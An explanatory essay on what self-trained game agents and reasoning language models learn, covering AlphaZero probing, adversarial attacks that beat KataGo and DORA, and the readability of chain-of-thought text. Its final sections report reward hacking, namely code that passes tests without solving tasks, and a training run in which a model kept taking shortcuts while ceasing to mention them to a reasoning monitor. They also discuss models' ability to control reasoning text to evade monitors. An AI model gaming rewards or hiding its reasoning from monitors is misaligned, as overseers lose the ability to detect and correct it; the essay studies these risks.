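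In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019), agents played hide-and-seek in a simulated world with movable boxes and ramps. The hiders learned to build shelters from the boxes. The seekers then learned to climb over the walls with ramps, so the hiders put the ramps out of reach. These strategies would all make sense to a child. Later, the seekers found that they could stand on a box and ride it to the shelter. Real boxes do not work this way, but the simulator allowed it. The hiders then learned to lock the boxes in place before the seekers could use them.

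The designers helped produce the recognisable part of this sequence by supplying ramps and boxes and little else to use. The agents also needed an incentive to win before they used the ramps as ramps. Baker and colleagues compared competition with intrinsic motivation, in which agents earn rewards for exploring, and report that competition led to skills much closer to those that matter to people.

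Box riding looks strange because people expect the simulated world to follow the physics they know. The agents had learned only the simulator's physics, which allowed riding a box as well as climbing a ramp. Self-trained cars similarly drove round a stop line when the penalty applied only to crossing it. In both cases, the program enforced different rules from the ones its designers had in mind, and human design makes an agent's behaviour look familiar only where those rules match.

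### A problem that nobody designed for play

A matrix is a grid of numbers, and computers multiply matrices constantly. The usual method needs eight multiplications for two 2×2 matrices. According to Quanta Magazine's *Mathematicians Inch Closer to Matrix Multiplication Goal* (2021), Volker Strassen reportedly set out in 1969 to prove that eight was the minimum, and found a way to do it with seven. One of his seven products is

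(a₁₁ + a₂₂)(b₁₁ + b₂₂)

where a and b are entries of the two matrices. Multiplied out, it contains a₁₁b₂₂, which appears nowhere in the answer, so other products have to cancel it. The method also works when each entry is itself a block of numbers. Every doubling of the size then multiplies the work by seven instead of eight, and matrices with 1,024 rows need about 282 million multiplications instead of 1.07 billion. For n rows, the number grows as n to the power log₂ 7, or about 2.81.

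In 2022 DeepMind's AlphaTensor, a program based on AlphaZero, searched for such methods by playing a game for one player. Quanta Magazine (2022) explains that researchers can represent the multiplication as a three-dimensional array of numbers, T, and split it into simple parts:

T = u₁⊗v₁⊗w₁ + … + u_R⊗v_R⊗w_R

Each part stands for one multiplication. The list u determines which entries of the first matrix to add up, v does the same for the second, and w determines where the product goes in the answer. Each turn, the player subtracts one part from the array, aiming to reach zero in as few turns as possible. *Article Review*, a forum post, compares this to solving a Rubik's cube. AlphaTensor could choose each number in the lists from five values, which gives about 244 million moves for 2×2 matrices and more than 10⁵² for 5×5.

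AlphaTensor, which did not start from published methods, improved several records for multiplying matrices, including those for 4×4 and 5×5 matrices in an arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. The forum discussion *AI Has Not Put Human Mathematicians Out of Work Yet* describes how the mathematicians Kauers and Moosbauer quickly matched the 4×4 result with elementary methods and improved on the 5×5 one. The program's solutions were therefore within reach of human techniques. But each solution is a list of numbers, which anybody can check by multiplying everything out without learning why it works.

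OpenAI's results in 2026 gave mathematicians more to learn from. Researchers use an exponent, ω, to describe how fast two n × n matrices can be multiplied. It is the smallest power of n that the work can approach as the matrices grow. Decades of small improvements had lowered the best upper bound on ω to 2.371177. In October, OpenAI proved that ω is at most 9/4, but its proof did not spell out the method. Shpilka's *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (2026) and Pass's *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026) gave explicit versions before the end of the month.

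Pass builds on a trick from OpenAI's proof for getting more products out of fewer multiplications. Suppose we want to multiply a polynomial A by each of P₁, P₂, …, P_{c+1}. Instead of doing this directly, we multiply A by the c differences P_j − zP_{j+1}, where z is the polynomials' variable. When we shift the results and add them up, everything in the middle cancels:

AP₁ − z^c · AP_{c+1}

If c is large enough, the two remaining products do not overlap, so we can read off the first and work out the others one by one. There is also an empty space between them, and the trick uses it to carry part of one more product. This gives c + 2 results for c multiplications, at the cost of slightly longer polynomials. Repeating the trick in many variables yields any exponent above

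(3/2) · log(1 + 3/(c − 1)) / log(1 + 2/c)

As c grows, the ratio of the logarithms approaches 3/2, and the whole expression approaches 9/4. The method has no practical use because the saving appears only for extremely large matrices.

In November, OpenAI proved that 9/4 is also the lowest possible value. The computer scientist Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls that colleagues were often extremely confident that the answer was 2. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem*, reports that the proof also contained a result about another long-open problem, the size of circuits needed to tell whether all items in a list are different. Nobody at OpenAI noticed this result until two outside mathematicians pointed it out.

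The rules of matrix multiplication come from arithmetic, and people didn't keep using it because it was fun. Yet experts could explain OpenAI's upper bound within weeks, and Pass understood its central trick well enough to generalise it. So people can learn from an AI's solution even when no one designed the problem for human players. The case is harder to interpret than AlphaTensor's, because OpenAI's models almost certainly learned from human mathematics and may have picked up familiar techniques there. Mathematicians also choose problems on which they expect to make progress.

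### How much the rules explain

Go is a hard case for the selection argument. People made its rules and have kept playing it for many centuries, but AlphaGo Zero came to prefer corner variations that professionals did not know. This suggests that human-made rules are not enough to keep play recognisable.

A weaker version of the argument still holds. People judge a game by the play they see, so they can reject one that is dull for beginners or hopeless for experts, but they could not have rejected Go for what happens at a strength no one had reached. Selection should therefore lead agents to play like people at the levels people reach and have little influence beyond them. This fits AlphaGo Zero's training, in which it first learned professional sequences and later departed from them.

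Human rule design may therefore partly explain why self-trained agents pass through human strategies, but it is little help in predicting whether they stay there. A simpler explanation for why they pass through these strategies is that some strategies are good and fairly easy to find. Chess without castling supports this explanation, because its rules had not been selected over a long period and Kramnik could still follow most of AlphaZero's play.

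## What the networks represent and where they fail

AlphaZero and human players may have found the same chess openings because those openings are good and fairly easy to find, but the network and the people could still have different reasons for choosing them. A person brings out a knight to fight for the centre, while a network could choose the same move because of some regularity that no chess player has named. The reasons matter most in unfamiliar positions, where players who used to choose the same moves may choose different ones.

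### Reading a concept from the network

AlphaZero's network processes a chess position in 20 layers, and each layer puts out 16,384 numbers, called activations. For *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, researchers at DeepMind and Google, together with Vladimir Kramnik, tested whether they could read human chess concepts from these numbers. They used linear probes. A linear probe is a weighted sum of the activations in one layer:

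ĉ = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + b

Here the z's are activations and ĉ is the probe's estimate of a concept, such as how safe the king is. The researchers chose the weights w and the constant b so that the estimates came close to the true values in 100,000 positions from human games. A penalty kept most of the weights at zero, and the network itself did not change. They then scored the probe on 30,000 new positions:

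r² = 1 − Σ(c − ĉ)² / Σ(c − c̄)²

where c is the true value and c̄ is its average. A perfect probe scores 1, and a probe that always guesses the average scores 0.

A weighted sum is too simple to compute king safety directly from the board. If a probe does well on the trained network but badly on the board itself and on an untrained network, training has made the concept easier to read. Some of the concepts came from Stockfish's scoring formula, which contains a good deal of human chess knowledge written in by its programmers. The researchers added 116 of their own, such as whether a player has both bishops.

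Many of these concepts were readable. Probes predicted Stockfish's overall score with an r² above 0.75 after ten layers in networks that had trained for at least 64,000 steps. Probes could also detect whether the opponent threatened checkmate on the next move, so the network looks at least one move ahead even without search. Many concepts became readable about 32,000 steps into a run of a million, when AlphaZero was also adopting the familiar openings. A second training run gave similar results.

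AlphaZero's network only partly matched human concepts. Probes did poorly on some concepts, many of them about pawns. Stockfish's measure of threats became easier to read from the network as AlphaZero improved, then harder as it got stronger still. Stockfish's measure of material, the value of the pieces on the board, became harder to read from the later layers after about 100,000 training steps. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, found the same pattern in a different network that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but accuracy fell to 50–65% in deeper layers.

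One interpretation is that a strong network uses human concepts as intermediate steps and then computes something else from them. Another is that the later layers keep the same information in a form that a weighted sum cannot recover.

### Whether the network uses what a probe finds

A probe detects a correlation, so a probe for king safety might instead be responding to open lines near the king, which usually go with danger. The obvious check is to change the relevant activations and see whether the network's choices change, but *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* warns that this could put the network into a state that no real position produces.

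The researchers tested how well human concepts predicted the network's forecast of who would win. When they used only the piece counts for each side, the implied piece values approached the usual textbook values after about 128,000 training steps. Material mattered early in training, while king safety and piece mobility gained substantial weight only from about 32,000 steps.

Kramnik reached a similar account from the games alone, before seeing these results. He compared versions of AlphaZero saved at different points in training. The version from 16,000 steps misjudged the value of pieces in complicated exchanges, and it lost all 100 games to the version from 32,000 steps. That version underestimated attacks on its king and lost 79 of 100 games to the one from 64,000 steps. The later improvement was mostly in judging which attacks would succeed. Two quite different methods gave much the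 same order of learning, which makes it more likely that the probes had found something the program uses.

In all 12 of the most extreme cases where a probe's estimate of Stockfish's score was too favourable to White, White could take Black's queen, often halfway through an exchange of queens. Stockfish searches further when an exchange is under way, so its scoring formula can ignore the coming recapture. AlphaZero's search may stop in the middle of the exchange, so its network has to account for what comes next. The two programs divide the work between search and evaluation differently, so a human concept written for one fits the other imperfectly.

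### Two histories of the first move

If chess had one natural course of learning, AlphaZero's training might repeat the history of human chess. For the first move, it went the other way. The variety of first moves can be expressed as

H = −Σ p · log₂ p

where p is the probability of each move. A player with variety H is as unpredictable as one who chooses evenly among 2^H moves. AlphaZero's network began with all 20 legal moves equally likely and narrowed them down to the equivalent of about seven. In recorded human games from 1400 to 1800, the figure is only about 1.3, because nearly everybody moved the king's pawn two squares. By the end of the twentieth century, it had risen to about 3.7.

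The comparison is not quite fair to people. Only 135 human games survive from before 1800, mostly by relatively expert players, whereas AlphaZero's record includes its games as a complete beginner. Human beginners may have tried many first moves that nobody wrote down. AlphaZero's training also adds noise to its choice of moves, which keeps the network's choices somewhat varied.

Separate training runs also disagreed with one another. In the Ruy Lopez, a chess opening, Black has two main replies on the third move, which experts now consider about equally good. Two of four AlphaZero runs gave one of them, the Berlin Defence, a probability of about 90%, and the other two gave the older reply a probability nearly as high. AlphaZero's strong preference for the Berlin in the study of chess variants may therefore be partly due to chance in training. Because people took a long time to accept the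 Berlin as fully equal, a run that prefers it could be mistaken for one with deeper insight.

### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero learned

Probes can only find concepts that people already have. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts that people lack, and then tried to teach them to four grandmasters (*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, 2025; first version released in 2023).

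They began with positions in which two late versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, preferred different moves. In each position, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search chose with lines that it rejected. A concept, in their method, is a list of weights v with as few non-zero entries as possible that satisfies

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step, where z⁺ are the network's activations along the chosen line and z⁻ those along a rejected one. The weights thus pick out something that the chosen line has more of. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, the inequality runs the other way.

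Most such lists are useless, because they fit a single position or describe an idea that players know well. Schut and colleagues therefore filtered them twice:

1. **Teachability.** They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating a concept. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on the rest. A useful concept had to help more than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.
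2. **Novelty.** They tested whether they could rebuild the concept more accurately from patterns of activations in AlphaZero's games than from patterns in human games. This removed another 27.1% of what was left.

Fewer than 1.8% of the candidate concepts passed the filtering. Many of the rejected candidates were probably not knowledge at all, so this figure doesn't measure how much of AlphaZero's knowledge can be taught. But the grandmasters saw only concepts that another learner had already picked up from examples, so their results don't show whether people could learn any of the others.

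The four grandmasters had all held world championship titles. Each solved puzzles drawn from three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions to them, and then solved new puzzles. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before study | Correct after study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
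| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the grandmasters went from 25% correct to 47%. In one puzzle, White can develop a bishop to a natural square at once, and the grandmaster chose this move. AlphaZero first puts the bishop on a different square, where it provokes Black into advancing a pawn, then retreats it to the natural one. The pawn's advance weakens Black's king just enough that White can later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and stand better. Without the pawn move, the same sacrifice loses. Players know both provocation and queen sacrifices, but one of the grandmasters described a similar plan from the same concept as "not natural". The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of four puzzles before studying it and two of four afterwards.

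The sample shows that such teaching is possible but is too small to show much more. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two. If study had no effect and each change was equally likely to be a rise or a fall, at least eight of the ten changes would be rises about one time in 18. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but with eight rises, two falls and that average, the standard error has to be at least 0.32. The gain is then at most 2.7 standard errors above zero, which is still reasonable evidence of an improvement.

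It is harder to tell what caused the improvement, because the study had no comparison group of grandmasters who studied other difficult positions. After seeing a dozen surprising solutions, a player may look harder for surprising moves. Schut and colleagues mention this possibility but think it less likely with players this strong, who look for such moves anyway. A second group that studied random positions from AlphaZero's games would show whether this explains the improvement, as the same comparison did for the networks.

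This result does better on the explanation test than anything else in chess so far, because the grandmasters improved on positions they had not seen before. Yet neither they nor the researchers could say exactly what the concept was. Schut and colleagues offer descriptions, such as manoeuvres that span the whole board, but warn that these oversimplify. People may be able to learn part of a program's play from examples, without a rule they could write down, as they learn much of their own.

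### A guess at a hidden base

Researchers who use probing start with a human concept and look for it in the network. Straka and colleagues instead started with the parts of their self-trained Generals.io agent and checked whether any had a clear meaning. Its network has 56 attention heads. Each head determines how much information one part of the computation takes from each of 64 patches of the map, which are blocks of three by three squares.

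Most heads had no clear meaning, and many seemed to change their function when the game changed, for example at the first contact with the enemy. One head was different. Across 2,048 games of self-play, Straka and colleagues recorded which patch it drew on most and compared that with the true position of the enemy's base, the general:

| Stage of the game | On the right patch | Within one patch |
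|---|---|---|
| Before contact | 3% | 23% |
| After contact, general still unseen | 32% | 79% |
| General revealed | 94% | 99% |
| Random guess | 1.6% | 12% |

A random guess over the whole map is easy to beat, because the rules already exclude the area near the player's own base and the first contact gives a direction. In one game that Straka and colleagues show, contact narrowed the likely area to about a third of the map. A random guess within that third would find the right patch about 5% of the time, so 32% is still much better. In the same game, the head's focus narrowed further while the enemy stayed out of sight. Straka and colleagues suggest that the lack of an attack made the nearer positions less likely, because an enemy there could already have arrived.

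A human player would find this reasoning familiar. But this head is the best of 56, chosen because it looked meaningful, and Straka and colleagues did not test whether the agent's moves depend on it. Most of what the network computes remains unexplained, even though the game is fairly simple and the agent's builders have complete access to the network.

### A trap for superhuman Go programs

AlphaGo Zero learned to judge the life and death of groups within its first day of training, and for years players have trusted similar programs to settle such questions. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues found a large group that KataGo could not judge. They trained an attacking program against a fixed copy of KataGo. In ordinary self-play, a program's search uses its own network to predict the opponent's replies. The attacker's search used KataGo's network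 instead, so the attacker could learn which mistakes KataGo would make.

The attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, though it was not good at Go in general. It let KataGo form a loop of connected stones around a small group of the attacker's stones, then slowly surrounded the loop from outside. KataGo continued to treat the loop as safe until the stones could no longer be saved, and lost dozens of them at once. More search helped, but KataGo still lost 72% of the games with ten million simulations per move, far more than in normal play.

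People could understand and use the plan. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player and one of the researchers, learned it from the attacker's games and won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo program on a public server, without computer help during play. The plan also worked against other leading Go programs. A competent human opponent would normally notice that the loop was running out of room.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues then tested three defences in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024). The first came from KataGo's developers, who had added positions with such loops to its training. This stopped the original attacker, but a newly trained one won 91% of its games. The researchers also alternated between training new attackers and training KataGo to resist them, and after several rounds a fresh attacker still won 81%. Finally, they replaced the type of network. KataGo's network passes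 information between neighbouring points, and one suspicion was that it loses track when a chain runs in a circle. A transformer, which can connect distant points directly, still lost 78% of its games to a new attacker, so the original design is unlikely to be the only cause. Most of the successful new attacks were again variants of the loop.

These rates come from 2024, and KataGo has kept training since, so they may not apply to the networks people use in 2026. Shin Jinseo's wins over KataGo in July 2026 are no evidence either way, because Shin won by playing good, careful Go without relying on this trap. A defence that stops known attacks can still fail against a new attacker, as the first defence did. To show that the weakness has gone, researchers would have to make a determined attempt to train new attackers against the current networks and fail.

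### DORA's trained opponent

DORA's results in two-player Diplomacy show that a match against people can reveal little about such weaknesses. The leading players who faced it scored only 22% after correction for luck. Bakhtin and colleagues then trained opponents solely to beat the same fixed version of DORA.

An opponent that treated DORA as a black box and learned by trial and error won 77.0% of its games. A second opponent started from DORA's networks and continued training with DORA's method, but looked for the best reply to DORA instead of an equilibrium. It won 90.5%. When DORA also searched during play for good orders that its network had overlooked, the second opponent still won 85.8%.

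Bakhtin and colleagues give two reasons why a superhuman agent can lose so badly. In games with very many possible actions, an agent can be better than the best human players and still be far from perfect. Superhuman Go programs, for example, can differ by more than 1,000 Elo points. Hidden information, here the other player's orders, also makes attack easier than defence. To be safe, an agent has to choose its orders at random, in the right proportions. An opponent that knows those proportions can choose the best reply each turn and doesn't have to be unpredictable itself.

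The trained opponents had advantages that no person has, including as many games as they needed, and the stronger one started with a copy of DORA's networks. Still, the gap between 22% and 90.5% is a reason for caution about other matches. Pim Niemeijer won only one of 20 Stratego games against Ataraxos, so Ataraxos probably has no weakness that is easy to exploit. But his result doesn't usefully limit how often a trained opponent could win.

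### Why self-play leaves gaps

The equilibrium strategy of a two-player zero-sum game has no such weakness, so the gaps come from the approximation. An agent's average loss from mistakes can be written as

L = Σ d(s) · e(s)

where d(s) is how often a game reaches a situation of type s and e(s) is how much the agent's mistakes cost it there. Self-play mostly corrects mistakes that are common in games between copies. Suppose that one game in a million reaches a kind of position that the agent should win but always loses. The mistake then costs it one win in a million, which is far too little to notice in testing, and training rarely sees an example. An attacker who can bring about the same position in nine games out of ten will win at least 90% of the time. The agent has not changed at all. The attacker has changed d.

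Copies of a network also tend to share its mistakes. If both sides of a training game treat a looped chain as safe, neither is likely to attack it, and the game may end without showing that the chain was in danger. Search tends to miss the danger too, because it relies on the network's forecasts until it reaches the capture. Noise in training makes some unusual positions more common, but a trap that takes dozens of coordinated moves is very unlikely to arise by chance.

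A network can also lose knowledge it gained earlier in training, which is why AlphaStar's league kept old opponents. Straka and colleagues used a simpler method for their Generals.io agent, deploying an average of the network's weights over roughly the last thousand rounds of training. After the early stage of training, the averaged network was about 65 Elo points stronger than the latest one. They suspect this is partly because it keeps replies to opponents that the latest version no longer meets. They did not train an opponent to look for the agent's weaknesses, so its ten weeks at the top of the public ladder, like DORA's wins, do not show whether such an opponent could beat it.

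These gaps limit what we can conclude from humanlike play. When a person handles a hundred dying groups correctly, we assume they will recognise the next one, because people who have learned the idea usually apply it to odd shapes too. KataGo's play in ordinary games supported the same assumption about KataGo, but the assumption was wrong. Expert commentary and counts of matching moves rely mainly on positions from normal games, and researchers fitted and tested the chess probes on positions from human games. Even if a probe reads a concept accurately in those positions, the network's concept may differ from the human one in positions that people seldom reach.

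A fairer comparison would also account for how exploitable people are. Someone who could play millions of games against a grandmaster who forgot each one might well find traps that work every time, but nobody can run that test. Part of the weakness in these tests comes from freezing the agent, which stops it from learning from its losses. A person who lost a huge group to a loop would probably watch for loops in the next game. But KataGo kept losing to new versions of the trap even after its developers had trained it on examples, while most amateurs would need to see the trick only a few times to avoid it.

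## Reasoning text in language models trained by reinforcement

Researchers need probes to learn what a chess network has worked out, but many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) compares this text, called a chain of thought, to the notes people make while solving a hard maths problem. A model can compute only so much in one step, so it writes down an intermediate result and reads it back to continue. People can read this text too, and OpenAI has used it to catch a model misbehaving during training.

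### What the game evidence predicts

A language model first learns to predict human text. To turn it into a reasoning model, developers give it problems whose answers a program can check, and train it to make the reasoning text that led to correct answers more likely. This is reinforcement learning without an opponent, so it isn't strictly self-play. But the same network writes and reads the reasoning text, as when a Hanabi agent gives hints to its own copy. Often, the reward doesn't depend on whether a person could follow that text.

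Agents that trained only with copies of themselves settled on arbitrary conventions, because many codes worked equally well. If the same holds for reasoning text, it should drift away from ordinary language when only the answer is rewarded, and separate training runs should drift in different directions. A strong pull towards human text should reduce the drift, as anchoring to human play did in Diplomacy.

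These predictions are inferred from games, and the drift could be much slower in language models. A Hanabi agent that invents a code has no older language to give up, whereas a language model's knowledge comes from human text and may be hard to use in any other form.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, trained a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero at the Chinese company DeepSeek with almost no constraints on its reasoning. They started from a base model that had learned from web pages and e-books. They skipped the usual stage of imitating worked solutions, because human patterns of reasoning might limit what the model could discover. The model earned rewards for correct answers and for putting its reasoning between the required markers. It wrote 16 responses to each question, and training compared the reward r of each response with the others:

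A = (r − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If four of the 16 responses are correct and all have the right format, each correct one gets an A of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the whole text of a response more likely when A is positive and less likely when A is negative. An odd phrase that happens to appear in a correct response therefore becomes more likely, along with the steps that led to the right answer.

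On AIME 2024, an American school mathematics contest, the model's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its reasoning became longer, it began to check its work and try other approaches, and its use of the word "wait" suddenly increased. People would recognise these habits from their own problem solving. But the text was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese in the middle of a solution.

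The pull towards human text was weak. Guo and colleagues used a KL penalty with a weight of only 0.001. If the model was a thousand times as likely as the reference model to write a certain response, the penalty was about 0.006, far less than the gain from a correct answer. They also replaced the reference with the latest version of the model every 400 steps, in a run of 10,400. After the first 400 steps, the penalty therefore pulled the model towards a recent version of itself and no longer directly towards human text. DeepNash's reference moved during training in much the same way.

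Mixing languages fits the prediction of drift, but it is a mild form. Sullivan and Koller (2026) point out in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* that bilingual people switch languages too. The base model had learned mostly from Chinese and English text, so a reader who knew both could still follow the switches. Wang, Lange and colleagues (2025) note in *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* that researchers disagree about whether mixing helps or harms the answers.

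### The price of one language

For the public model, DeepSeek-R1, Guo and colleagues first trained the base model on thousands of examples of reasoning in a conversational, human style. They then returned to reinforcement learning and added a reward equal to the share of words in the target language. To test how this reward affected performance, they trained a smaller model with and without it. With the reward, mathematics scores stayed level and coding scores fell slightly.

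The scores of the full-sized model at each stage show larger losses, and later training did not make up all of them:

| Stage | AIME 2024 | Chinese school olympiad | Graduate-level science | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9% | 88.1% | 75.8% | 50.0% |
| After examples of readable reasoning | 59.0% | 58.0% | 66.1% | 57.5% |
| After reinforcement with the language reward | 74.0% | 73.9% | 70.7% | 63.5% |
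| Finished R1 | 79.8% | 78.8% | 71.5% | 65.9% |

Guo and colleagues attribute the drop in the second row to the small number of examples. The finished model did better than R1-Zero on two of these tests and worse on the other two. The stages also differed in their training data, so the table doesn't show how much performance was lost by making the reasoning readable. In the smaller experiment, which isolated that effect, the loss was small.

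In *Think Natively* (2025), removing a similar reward from a small multilingual model raised its accuracy, because the model reasoned less well in languages other than English. But the model then responded to every question in English, whatever language the question was in. An English speaker would have found this text easier to read, so rewarding a model for using one language is not the same as rewarding it for being readable.

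The worked examples a model trains on before reinforcement may matter as much as the reward. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) compares training runs with and without them. Without them, one model's reasoning became incoherent partway through training, and the model then stopped reasoning in text altogether while still earning the reward for correct format. Two runs that began with examples kept coherent reasoning under the same learning method. Under a different method, a model that had also started from examples made its reasoning shorter and shorter. A human starting point therefore helps, but the style can still change later in training. AI agents in Diplomacy also drifted when nothing kept them close to human play.

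### Drift on unfamiliar problems

Sullivan and Koller define language drift as the average, over many prompts, of

Σ P(t) · log(P(t) / π(t))

where P(t) is the probability that people would write text t in reply to the prompt, and π(t) is the probability that the model would. The penalty that kept self-trained drivers close to human driving has the same form. Sullivan and Koller prove that training on correct answers alone sets no upper limit on drift, because a model can change its reasoning text in any way that leaves the answers alone. Supervised training does set a limit, since it compares the model with a fixed collection of texts.

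They also prove that any cap on drift lowers the highest reward a model could reach. Their definition of drift covers much more than readability, so the proof doesn't show that readable reasoning must be less accurate. Drift also grows when a model stops making mistakes that people make. A model that almost always wrote the best human solution in plain English would have drifted enormously. Sullivan and Koller reply that on problems people can't solve, a correct answer after typical human reasoning means that the words have changed meaning. But a model can also reach the answer through new reasoning in ordinary words, as mathematicians do when they prove something for the first time.

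The proofs describe what training permits and not what usually happens. Reinforcement learning tends to find solutions close to the original model, so Sullivan and Koller expected drift mainly on problems the model could not already solve. They trained three small models on school mathematics, using both methods and five runs of each. They then showed parts of the reasoning, without the question, to other language models and asked them to guess the answer the text was leading to. The last two columns compare reinforcement with supervised training, and negative numbers mean that reinforcement made the text harder to follow:

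| Model | Correct before training | Correct after reinforcement | Readability to outside models | Readability to other runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 8% | 23% | −0.24 | −0.17 |
| Gemma | 3% | 12% | −0.17 | −0.09 |
| Qwen | 61% | 79% | +0.02 | +0.56 |

Qwen could already solve most of the problems and mainly had to learn to stop after giving its answer. The text of the two models that had to learn something new became harder to follow, but Qwen's did not. The difference remained when Sullivan and Koller compared versions with similar accuracy, so accuracy does not fully explain it.

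They conclude from the last column that each Llama and Gemma run developed its own way of writing. That would match the Hanabi agents that could not play with agents from other runs. But text that is harder for every reader would also be harder for models from other runs, so the evidence for separate codes is weaker than the evidence for drift. Comparing how well each model follows its own text and text from the other runs would help separate the two explanations. The models were also tiny by current standards, and none of them became as hard to read as some passages from leading models.

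### How readable leading models are

Leading models sometimes write nonsense. Sullivan and Koller reproduce a passage of reasoning from OpenAI's GPT-5 that includes stray quotation marks and the line "Ear illusions." The evaluation group METR found the passage. Sullivan and Koller also describe an odd dialect in the writing of Anthropic's Claude models, in which "only owners can land" means that only owners can merge a change into a program. Users have built translators for it. A dialect like this is more like office jargon than a secret code, because an outsider can learn it from a few examples.

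Individual passages don't show how common the problem is. *Monitoring Monitorability* measures how well one model can detect properties of another model's behaviour, such as misconduct, from that model's reasoning. Leading models were generally but not perfectly monitorable, and longer reasoning usually made them easier to monitor. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) proposes a stricter measure, in which a weaker model receives the beginning of a stronger model's reasoning and must continue it successfully. This resembles cross-play because the two models did not train together.

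Such measurements use language models as readers, but people may still struggle to follow text that another model can. In user studies for *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), people rated how well they could anticipate the next steps in different kinds of reasoning. Step-by-step solutions generated by a conventional algorithm scored 4.82 out of 5, compared with 4.45 for summaries of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and 4.29 for explanations written afterwards. So even text that a model has rewritten for people can be harder to anticipate than a plain list of correct steps.

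Newer models may also leave more out of their written reasoning. *Capable yet Parsimonious* (2026) compares reasoning from several leading models and finds that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra settles on a correct approach earlier than the others, works out elementary steps internally and writes down only the crucial ones. Human experts skip obvious steps too, so this may make the text easier for a specialist to read, but it also leaves less for a monitor to check. The comparison uses reasoning that the researchers prompted the models to write, which may differ from the models' hidden reasoning, although the two kinds performed similarly in open models.

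OpenAI tested whether models can deliberately change how their reasoning looks, as they would need to do to hide something from a monitor, and most did badly. It found that this control improved somewhat with model size but fell with longer reasoning and with more training after the initial stage. Pachocki and colleagues (2026) later reported in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase this control. The effect of training therefore seems to depend on the kind of training. It may also differ between companies, since Cheng (2026) notes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* that Google's Gemini models have more control over their reasoning than OpenAI's, and that Gemini 3.1 Pro has the most of all.

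### Whether unreadable text does any work

An unreadable passage may carry information in a compressed form. Sullivan and Koller cite work by Zhu and colleagues (2026), who prompted models to shorten texts until people could no longer read them. The shortened texts were still almost as useful to models. This required no special training, so current models can already use text that people can't read.

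But a passage can also help without carrying any information. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes giving leading models fixed sequences of irrelevant tokens, the small units of text that models process. The models used the extra room to compute more before they answered. So if removing a strange passage lowers a model's accuracy, the passage was not necessarily a message in an unknown language. Replacing it with equally long filler would be a better test, because a drop in accuracy would then suggest that the passage's content mattered.

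Reasoning can also be easy to read without affecting the answer. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) finds that a model rewarded only for its answers may write reasoning that doesn't affect the answer or isn't enough to check it. Supervised training on worked solutions made concrete steps and explicit calculations more common. This gives readers more to check, but a model can still reach its answer in some other way.

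### Readable but untruthful

Reasoning can be easy to follow and still mislead the reader. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) discusses an example that Google found by accident. During a training run, a penalty meant to discourage shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut is a way to earn the reward without doing the task properly, such as writing code that passes the tests but doesn't solve the problem.

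Cheng quotes the figures from Google's safety report on the model, which describes the run as small and not part of any production model. Terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning. But features of the solutions that indicate shortcuts became 26% more common, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Counting only the terms would therefore have wrongly suggested that the problem was shrinking.

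A model can avoid such a penalty by giving up shortcuts or by no longer writing about them. Shortcuts still earned reward in this run, so giving them up would have lost the model more reward than not mentioning them. In a comparable run in which the penalty was calculated without the reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change. The model still mentioned nearly two thirds of its shortcuts at the end, so its reasoning was less reliable as a warning but still somewhat useful.

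OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* (2025) showed that GPT-4o could read a stronger model's reasoning and detect when it was cheating. Adding such a monitor to the reward made agents more capable and better behaved, as long as training did not optimize too strongly against the monitor. The researchers warned that using the monitor this way could also teach models to hide what they were doing.

Anchoring a model to human text does not solve this problem. People who cheat rarely write down that they are cheating, so keeping a model strongly anchored to human text could make its reasoning fluent and innocent-looking without changing what it does. In games, researchers can compare a move with what people play, but they need to compare reasoning text both with what people write and with what the model did.

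### Training models to be checked

Instead of copying human writing, developers can reward a model for solutions that a weaker reader can check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, did this with a game that repeats three steps:

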